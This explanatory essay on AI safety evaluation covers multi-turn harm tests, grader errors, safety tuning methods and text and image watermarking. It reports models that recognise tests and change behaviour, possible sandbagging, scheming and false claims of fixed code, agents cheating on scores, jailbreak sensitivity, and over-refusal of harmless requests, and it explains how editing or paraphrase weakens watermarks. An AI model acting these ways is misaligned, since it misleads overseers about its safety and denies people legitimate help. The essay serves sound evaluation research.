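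Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how Anthropic tests models over whole conversations. One AI model plays the user and reacts to what the tested model says, so the conversation can differ each time. In one example, the user seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and only the conversation as a whole reveals a plan for a romance scam. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

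Counting a conversation as a failure if any reply is harmful makes sense, but it changes what the harm rate measures. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies has about an 18% chance of failing. A company that switches from testing single prompts to testing conversations may therefore report a much higher rate for the same model, so readers need to know which unit it used.

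Transluce, a research lab that tests AI systems, ran one of the largest evaluations of this sort. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly when the signs were less clear, for example in creative writing or role-play about suicide. A benchmark of mostly obvious cases would have shown the improvement but missed many of the remaining failures.

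The simulated users were probably more realistic than most, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps most people use. Few outsiders get such access, so a typical outside test measures a version of the model that most consumers don't use.

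Ordinary benchmarks resemble everyday use even less. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real messages. This gap is unsurprising, since the tests are meant to imitate attackers. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but researchers have no large public collection of those for comparison. Because the test prompts differ from everyday messages, the 0.57% bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. A clean result sets no limit on the harm rate in use without a further argument connecting the test prompts with real ones.

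Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. This is even harder for systems that use tools or work with other AI systems, because more things can vary from one run to the next.

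### Graders that miss harm, and prompts the model has seen

A clean result is less informative if the grader misses harmful answers. If the grader catches 80% of them and never raises a false alarm, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.72% on the true rate, which is tolerable compared with 0.57% for a perfect grader. A grader that misses one type of harm every time is much worse, because no number of prompts will reveal that harm.

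AI graders do seem to have weaknesses of this kind. Kumari's list, taken from Anthropic's recommendations, includes favoring longer responses and models from the grader's own developer. A grader may also rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even though harmful information follows. This error could become more common over time if safety tuning teaches a model to add warnings to everything.

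Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. A clean result leaves no flagged answers to review, so the experts would have to check answers that the grader called safe, and they might find no failures in a sample of 200. It is more efficient to also give the grader a set of answers that experts have already judged harmful, including subtle ones, and count how many it misses. The experts also need to report how often they disagree with each other, because the grader can't agree with all of them when they do.

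The other common reason for a score that is too good is contamination, which means the model has already seen the questions in training. This is particularly misleading in safety tests, because a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings while being no less likely to give the same help when asked differently. Kaur distinguishes this behavioural safety from structural safety, which holds however the request is worded, and wants companies to report how consistently a model responds to reworded versions of the same request.

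Developers can measure how much familiarity with a public benchmark improves a model's score by writing new prompts for the same hazards and comparing the results. If a model fails on 0.2% of the public set and 3% of the new one, familiarity accounts for most of the difference, provided the new prompts aren't harder. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason, and AILuminate's secret prompts serve the same purpose.

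### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also considers the possibility that a model could deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of being released.

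OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which tests made some models look worse than they were. These models often engaged in what OpenAI calls metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they detect a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model infers about the test's purpose.

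Even so, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. If this holds more widely, a benchmark may be a fair guide to which of two models is safer but a poor guide to how often either fails. A clean result would then be poorly suited to its main use, which is to estimate an upper limit on a model's failure rate.

A larger benchmark may not help here. If a model recognises a test and adopts one policy throughout, its 520 safe answers all follow from the same decision, and the company would learn little more about how the model behaves elsewhere from another 5,000 prompts. Kaur makes this argument in more mathematical terms, and adds that a check against a known unsafe model can also mislead if the model under test is better than the unsafe one at recognising tests.

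Developers try to make their tests more realistic instead. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. When it tests agents, another model simulates the responses of the tools they use. Inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that it is a test, and OpenAI says that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. It therefore also monitors how models behave when its own staff use them for work, where there is no test to recognise. However, rare failures may take a long time to appear there, and the monitoring can miss them.

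Realistic tests carry their own risks. Some evaluations run with the normal safeguards switched off. After incidents during its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but it gave the company fewer chances to see how its models behave online. Readers of a clean result should know whether the company had recently dropped some of the more demanding tests.

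### What to publish beside a score

According to Ryan, Anthropic's priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Kaur proposes a longer template, with 22 entries for each category of harm, which overlaps with the STREAM checklist but concentrates on the statistics. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate.

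The table combines the most useful of these numbers, with invented values for the chatbot's final test of 1,000 conversations.

| What to publish | Example for the imagined chatbot |
|---|---|
| The harm, and what counts as a failure | Endorsing a delusion in any reply of a conversation |
| Exact version and safeguards | Release version, with the filter on |
| Failures and trials, in the same unit | 10 of 1,000 conversations |
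| 95% interval, before correcting for similar prompts | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Families of similar prompts, and the effective sample | 40 scenarios with 25 versions each; about 294 if *ρ* is 0.1 |
| The grader's errors, judged by experts | Misses 15% of harmful conversations, flags 0.2% of harmless ones |
| Result for a model known to be unsafe | 710 of 1,000 conversations |
| Result on newly written prompts | 7 of 500 conversations |
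| Harmless requests refused | 24 of 600 |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Mentioned a test in 60 conversations; the true number may be higher |

A laboratory could fill in the counts and the interval in an afternoon, because that only requires reporting what it already knows. Kaur thinks this is true of most of the template, but checking the grader against psychiatrists, building an unsafe version of the chatbot and writing 500 new conversations would be expensive. A company that can't afford all of this before every release could start by publishing the number of failures and the number of trials, which costs nothing and lets a reader calculate the basic interval.

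## Safety tuning: what the training changes and how well it holds

A company that finds the harm rate on its benchmark too high usually trains the model further. Google names the methods it uses for this but doesn't publish harm rates with and without them, so readers can't tell from its reports how much the training lowered the rate. Controlled studies provide better evidence. In these, researchers compare versions of a model that differ only or mostly in their safety tuning.

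### Three ways to train an answer

Suppose someone asks the imagined chatbot which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and how much of them it would take to fill a small bathroom with the gas. Many bottles carry the first answer as a safety warning on the label, but the question about quantity could come from a worried parent, a crime novelist or somebody who wants to hurt a flatmate.

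In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects questions with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that each word of the good answer becomes more likely. Here, a good answer names the products to keep apart, explains what to do after an accident and leaves out the quantities. After thousands of examples, the model answers similar questions in a similar way, but it may not do so when the question is about solvents in a workshop. It also learns whatever else the examples have in common. If every example containing the word "poisonous" ends in a refusal, the model may refuse to say which mushrooms are poisonous.

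Preference training starts from the model's own answers. Suppose the chatbot writes three: A refuses, B explains everything including the quantities, and C gives the warning without the quantities. Reviewers prefer C to A, and A to B. The reviewers can be people or another AI model, which is cheaper. From many such choices, the company trains a reward model, which predicts how highly reviewers would rate any answer. It then trains the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

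*J*(*π*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

- *x* is a prompt, such as the question about the bathroom, and *y* is an answer the chatbot writes to it.
- *π* is the chatbot in training, which gives each possible answer a probability, and *π*₀ is a copy from before this stage.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for the answer, and E means the average over the training prompts and the chatbot's answers.
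- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the copy's. It is zero if they haven't moved at all.
- *β* sets the penalty for moving. *J*(*π*) is the average reward minus that penalty.

Without the penalty, the chatbot could start giving strange answers that the reward model overrates. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, has the same goal but trains the chatbot on the reviewers' choices themselves, without a separate reward model. The formula has no term for safety, so if the reviewers had preferred A to C, the same training would have produced a chatbot that refuses to say which bottles to keep apart.

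The third method trains a model to reason over written rules. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment and used it for its o1 and o3 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps. The developer puts the relevant safety policy in front of the question and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering. It records the reasoning and the answer, and another model discards the unsafe examples. Next, the developer trains the chatbot on the remaining questions, reasoning and answers without the policy, so the chatbot learns to recall the rules without being shown them. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards as in the formula.

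With this training, the chatbot might reason that general warnings are fine but quantities would help someone cause harm, and so give answer C. The same rule covers the workshop solvents, even if no training example mentioned them. However, the answers can only be as good as the rule. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required an outright refusal if a question looked too much like a request for instructions. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. If the user says they want to use the gas to harm a flatmate, the model should refuse to give even the general part of the answer.

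### Which layer did the work

All three methods change the model's weights, so their effect stays with the model wherever it is used. System instructions are text that a company places before each conversation and can rewrite quickly without any training. For the bathroom question, the company could instruct the chatbot to leave out quantities, or use a filter to block an answer that contains them. Tuning makes the chatbot less likely to write them in the first place.

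Real products combine safety training with other safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists a model trained to be safe, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer, scans that block unsafe outputs in some conversations, and systems that look for patterns across conversations. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable turned away more of the dangerous biology questions than Mythos in a test, the difference would come from the safeguards around the model.

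A test of the whole product can't separate the layers. The imagined chatbot ended up with a harm rate of 1% on its benchmark. That could mean that tuning cut the rate from 8% to 2% and the filter halved it, or that tuning did nothing and the filter caught seven of every eight harmful answers. To find out, the company has to test the combinations:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8% | 1.6% |
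| After tuning | 2% | 1% |

In this example, tuning lowers the harm rate by six percentage points on its own but by only 0.6 points when the filter is on, because both layers catch many of the same blatant cases. Tuning's share of the total improvement therefore depends on whether its effect is measured with or without the filter. Adding system instructions as a third layer would make eight combinations to test.

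Tuning is also harder to switch off than a filter. To test a model without it, the company needs a copy from before the tuning or a variant with less of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports one such test, in which a variant with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated influence campaign. That shows what the model could do if the training failed. Anthropic also tested the normal model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, which shows more clearly what the model itself contributes.

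### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, compared refusal training with another kind of tuning. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the question whether to comply or refuse, which makes its answers depend too much on wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked how to ignite a material used in fireworks, but refused when a slightly blunter question asked for the same information.

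Their alternative, safe completion, bases the reward on the answer. One model scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. In the bathroom example, answer B might be perfectly helpful but clearly unsafe, so it gets 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Answer C, the warning without quantities, might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so training pushes the chatbot toward it.

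Multiplying the scores still allows some trade-off between helpfulness and safety. An answer that hints at a quantity might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, slightly more than C's. Whether a model learns to give such hints depends on how much lower the safety score is for borderline answers.

For the controlled experiment, the OpenAI researchers trained two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data, changing only the type of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers per prompt, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers think these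 extra failures were probably less severe.

It also scored higher on helpfulness, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. On that scale, a bare refusal gets 1, the lowest score, and an answer that adds safety education gets 2, so a model trained to explain its refusals gains almost automatically. The smaller gains on harmless and ambiguous requests are arguably better evidence of usefulness.

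The grader applied OpenAI's content policy, and the training rewarded answers that followed it, so an independent check was important. Yuan and colleagues gave 2,000 of the prompts to outside reviewers who hadn't seen the policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly unsafe.

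OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, and found larger gains. On requests about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 is also a more capable model, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the training. The controlled experiment shows that one kind of tuning works better than another, but it doesn't show how much either achieves because it didn't include a model without safety tuning.

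### Training a model not to scheme

Another experiment applied rule-based training to dishonesty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers couldn't observe secret aims, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

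Researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception. They then ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these environments independently and by different methods, so the models couldn't succeed just by repeating what they had practised. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained.

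Covert actions fell by about 97% on unfamiliar tests, but some of this improvement may come from the models noticing that they were being tested. The training made the models more likely to recognise tests. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, covert actions increased, and when they added such remarks, covert actions decreased.

The other finding comes from an internal OpenAI test built to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. The deception rate in this test fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test use different methods and aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. The second result is probably more relevant to someone who wants to know whether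 ChatGPT really fixed their code.

A model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it better would get the same good score. The researchers looked for the difference in the models' written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning reflects what the models are doing. The rules also require a model to assume a violation whenever it is unsure, and to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply. This training could make a model awkward to work with, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how often it refused ordinary tasks.

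### Ten failures and a very large number of attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much broader set of before-and-after comparisons. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had presented an earlier agent that reduced some of the same faults.

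For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the target model for about half an hour on one processor, and see the model's score on three to five benchmarks. It could see the benchmarks' names but not their questions, and it wasn't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

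The score measures how much a method closes the gap between the untuned model and a perfect result. If a model was honest in 40% of cases before tuning and 70% after, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

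The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap for deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is lopsided. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well partly by luck.

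More importantly for safety tuning, the gains mostly carried over to tests that the agents had not been trying to improve. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untuned model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, after the researchers trained those models in the same way. In a separate audit, where an AI tester held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the tuned models did better on almost every fault.

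But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A company that tunes a model until a benchmark improves and then publishes that benchmark score may have shown very little. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, a set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% is probably too high, because the agent had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 solutions. The result isn't evidence that 2,400 examples could replace the full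 training, which also has to address faults outside the list of ten.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that on tasks where people struggle to judge the work, automated research could produce compelling results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, which makes their results easier to trust but leaves open whether the approach works for faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

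### Whether the training lasts

Further training can weaken a model's safety tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chatbots even on ordinary, harmless data could make them less safe. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer customers' questions should therefore repeat the safety tests on its own version, because the original scores may no longer apply.

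Developers also keep training their models, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now teach models much of what they can do. Until someone does, the evidence shows that these methods can repair a fault, but not that the repair will last through such training.

A new release can also do worse than the previous one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of known jailbreaks, partly because of grading errors, while its reasoning model improved on the same test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after noticing that they had become easier to jailbreak. He credits the company with reporting this plainly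 and adds that the change only partly solved the problem. These regressions show that safety results don't automatically carry over from one version to the next, but not which part of the training caused the decline.

Safety tuning can also be weaker in languages other than English. Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in languages such as Zulu than in English. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the old rates are a poor guide to current products. In a 2025 review, Yong and other colleagues found that safety research still concentrated heavily on English. A good English score is therefore weak evidence of how any chatbot behaves in Zulu.

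Long conversations raise a similar problem. The audits by Chen and colleagues covered conversations of one, three and five turns, much shorter than the twenty or so messages it took the imagined chatbot to endorse a delusion. Safety results for single answers and for conversations also don't always change in the same direction. Claude Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 to single requests, mainly those about illegal substances. Over several turns, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

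### The cost in refused requests

Even a small increase in caution can make a chatbot refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and extra tuning makes the chatbot refuse another 1% of harmless requests, it turns away about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it could stop. That may be worthwhile for requests about weapons, but it isn't for requests about cleaning products.

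Safety tuning aims to make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses needlessly less often. Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 as an agent look more like a trade-off. Without the production safeguards, the model helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

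Researchers disagree about how much refusal behaviour to keep. Safe completion replaces many refusals with partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) agrees that safety built around refusals can be "shallow and brittle", but it proposes keeping the refusal boundary and making refusals more constructive by steering the model while it writes. For the person asking about bleach, either approach is better than an apology with no information.

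An unnecessary refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than from the model's safety tuning. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests in standard tests. It also explains that it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked can't tell whether the model or a classifier blocked it, and retraining the model wouldn't fix a faulty classifier.

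### Reading the tuning results in a system card

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card is fairly candid and includes several results that got worse, among them the agent's weak refusal of malicious requests. It is limited as evidence about tuning, however, because Anthropic compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5, which differs in its abilities as well as its safety training. A change in the harm rate could come from either.

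The summary also describes most of the changes in words such as "slightly lower" and "broadly comparable". Anthropic calls the tests its standard evaluations but does not say there whether staff also used them to guide the training, which is worth asking after Chen and colleagues' result with a single benchmark. The agent results without production safeguards help in judging the model, but customers get the model with the safeguards and would need both figures.

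OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 card that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed requests, so the test no longer provided a useful signal of small changes. For the jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, it removed the examples that all its models, including older ones, consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the score cannot be compared with results on the full test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on difficult prompts, jailbreaks over several turns and cases that users flagged. The flagged cases are especially valuable because they come from failures that people noticed in use.

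The missing baseline is the same model before its safety tuning, run on the same tests. The early version of Opus 4.8 that Chen and colleagues trained would be only a partial baseline, because it had already had some initial training on alignment-relevant data. A developer that keeps a copy from before any safety tuning could publish that copy's results in the system card next to the released model's, including the share of harmless requests each refused.

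## Provenance controls in laboratory and field tests

The imagined company marked its chatbot's pictures with a watermark and signed metadata. Outsiders can check these marks far more easily than red teaming or safety tuning, because anyone with a file and a working detector can look for them. Some companies now also mark text, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 did not cover.

### How a text can carry a watermark

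SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, pictures, audio and video. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how the text version, SynthID-Text, works in Google's Gemini chatbot.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only how the token is picked. A program combines a secret key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give each possible next token a value of 0 or 1. The values look random to anyone without the key. The program then draws two tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, or either one if they tie.

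Suppose the chatbot has written "The weather tomorrow will be", and the next word is "mild" with a probability of 50%, "cool" with 30% and "warm" with 20%. The key gives "cool" a 1 and the other two a 0. "Cool" is then chosen if it comes up in at least one of the two draws, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. "Mild" drops to 35% and "warm" to 14%. If the preceding four words were different, "mild" might get the 1 instead. Averaged over all the values the key could produce, each word keeps its original probability, so odd words don't become more common.

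The full method is a knockout tournament. With three rounds, eight candidates meet in pairs, the winners meet each other, and each round uses a fresh set of 0s and 1s. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. (That would take more than a billion candidates per word, so software can calculate the winner's odds instead of holding the matches.)

To detect the mark, a program needs the text and the key but not the language model. It recomputes the values for every token and averages them. In unmarked text about half the values are 1s, so the average is close to 0.5. In marked text it should be higher.

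How much the expected value rises depends on how uncertain the next word is. For the weather sentence, the two draws are different words 62% of the time, and the winner then has a value of 1 in 75% of cases. When both draws are the same word, it has a value of 1 in 50% of cases. The expected value after one round is therefore 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.66. But after "The capital of France is", both draws are almost certainly "Paris", so the expected value stays at about 0.5. A list of facts can therefore hold much less of a watermark than a story. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be less uncertain in more advanced models, so better models may be harder to watermark.

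### Short texts and wrong flags

A detector can flag an item that doesn't carry the mark (a false positive) or fail to flag one that does (a missed detection). Raising the average needed for a flag reduces false positives but increases missed detections.

The table gives a rough calculation for a simplified watermark with one round, in which marked texts score 0.6 on average. The threshold wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the false positive rate at which Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarks.

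| Length of text | Average needed for a flag | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.66 | 18% |
| 100 words | 0.62 | 37% |
| 200 words | 0.58 | 70% |
| 400 words | 0.56 | 96% |

SynthID-Text should need fewer words than this because its extra rounds provide more evidence per word. Detection is still more reliable on longer texts, so a detector that works well on essays may be nearly useless on a two-line comment. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a detector that leaves uncertain texts unclassified. Among the texts it did classify, it detected 95% of the watermarked ones, with a 1% false positive rate. A company that publishes such figures should also report how many texts the detector left unclassified.

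A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones when few of the texts it checks are marked. Suppose a website checks a million 400-word posts, of which 10,000 carry the mark and people wrote the rest. The detector in the table would flag 9,600 marked posts and 9,900 human ones, so people wrote more than half of the flagged posts.

If *q* is the share of posts with the mark, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*). When *q* is small, *f* has to be much smaller for flags to be reliable. A threshold with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag only 99 human writers, but it would detect about 6,100 of the marked posts instead of 9,600. A teacher deciding whether to punish a student should probably use the stricter threshold, while a researcher estimating how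 much of the web is AI-generated could use the looser one and correct for the errors.

The error rate also has to hold for the kind of text being tested. Dathathri and colleagues proposed a detector that learns from examples, but *TextSeal* (2026) reports that it gets sharply worse on unfamiliar text and needs retraining for each new setting. This criticism deserves some caution because *TextSeal* promotes a rival watermark. The plain average may be safer, since its false-positive rate follows from a known formula. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) found that the plain average performed about as well as a weighted one.

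Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark. Changing a word alters its own value and those of the next four words, because each word's value also depends on the four words before it. If an editor changes every tenth word, half the values become random, averaging 0.5, and the overall average in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.55. The detector would then find about 37% of the 400-word texts instead of 96%.

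Dathathri and colleagues list paraphrasing by another language model, which changes many of the words, among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. They found that SynthID-Text works about equally well on text the model wrote in different languages. Translating a finished text, however, replaces nearly every word, so the detector would probably do little better than chance.

### Marking pictures and signing files

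Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains that image watermarking alters the finished picture, whereas SynthID-Text works while the model is writing. Image watermarking software makes small changes to the pixels that a detector can pick up but people can't see. Even a modest picture has a million pixels, so it has far more room for a signal than 400 words do. The signal still has to survive everyday handling such as compression, which removes fine detail, and cropping, which removes part of the picture. A watermark that depended on fine detail or on one part of the picture would soon be lost.

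OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID watermarks to its images, and said that a watermark can be more durable than metadata when an image is screenshotted. Google announced wider use of SynthID on the same day in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026). Neither announcement reported how often the watermark survives alteration. A useful test would compress, crop and screenshot 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images, then report the missed detections and false positives for each change.

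The signed metadata usually follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and OpenAI. People see the metadata as "Content Credentials". A file's metadata can include OpenAI's name for the tool that made the file, the date, and other details of the file's history.

The company calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it together with the record, using a private key that only the company should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture or the date in the record, the check fails.

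A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this record for this file and that nobody has altered either one since, but not that the record is true. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, and a dishonest company could sign a false account of how it made a picture. The person checking also has to trust that the key belongs to the company named in the record.

Signed metadata is also easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting a picture, or changing its file format, can remove or break the metadata. This is the main argument for using both signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata can give a detailed history while it lasts, and the watermark can still link the picture to a company's tools after the metadata is gone.

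### Tests in live products

The largest live test of SynthID-Text measured whether users minded the watermark. Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the feedback on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. In a smaller study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions showed no significant preference. Thirty rounds of the tournament slowed one of Google's small models by only 0.57%. These results don't show how often the detector works on real text, but they leave companies with little reason to say that watermarking text would make their products worse.

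Outsiders have also checked where Google applies the mark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents a statistical test for a watermark in a model's answers that doesn't require the key. The researchers first ran it on a Gemma model with SynthID-Text switched on and found clear evidence of the mark in 100 repeated runs. They then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through its API and found none.

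This matched Google's account, which claimed the watermark for the Gemini website and app. The Gemma result makes the second finding much more convincing, because it shows that the test could detect SynthID-Text when it was there. Few of the steps that companies report have had a check of this sort. (Gemini 1.5 is an old model, so the result doesn't show what Google's programming interface does now.)

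The same approach works for social media. A newsroom can upload files it knows are marked, download them again and look at what users see. Suppose it uploads 200 pictures to one platform, and afterwards 190 still have the watermark, 40 still have the signed record, and 15 carry a label that a user could notice. Reporting only the 7.5% label rate would leave out the most useful finding, that the platform could have recognised almost all of the pictures by checking for the watermark.

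Such an audit should also include unmarked photographs, to count false labels. It should say whether the testers used the app or the website, and give the date of the test, since platforms change how they handle files. For example, Richardson and Kohli wrote in May 2026 that Instagram would start labelling photographs that carry Content Credentials from a camera. An audit from before that change would be a poor guide to Instagram afterwards.

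### Google's claims about SynthID and C2PA

In the foreword to its 2026 progress report, Google writes of "embedding provenance signals into every synthetic output". Outsiders can test part of this claim. If a researcher makes 299 pictures in the Gemini app and finds a mark on all of them, the share of unmarked pictures is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a clean benchmark result. The bound covers only that app and that kind of picture. Testing the claim for "every" output would require a list of all the products and interfaces that use Google's models to generate output, and a way to sample from each. Google doesn't control what other people generate with its downloadable Gemma models, and Dathathri and colleagues themselves say that enforcing watermarks on open models is difficult.

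Richardson and Kohli are more careful about metadata. They write that Google uses Content Credentials in "a growing number" of its tools, which means some don't have them yet.

They also report that Google has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. An earlier Google announcement, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, reported over 20 billion pieces of content. Neither figure shows what share of Google's output is watermarked, because Google doesn't say how much it generated in total.

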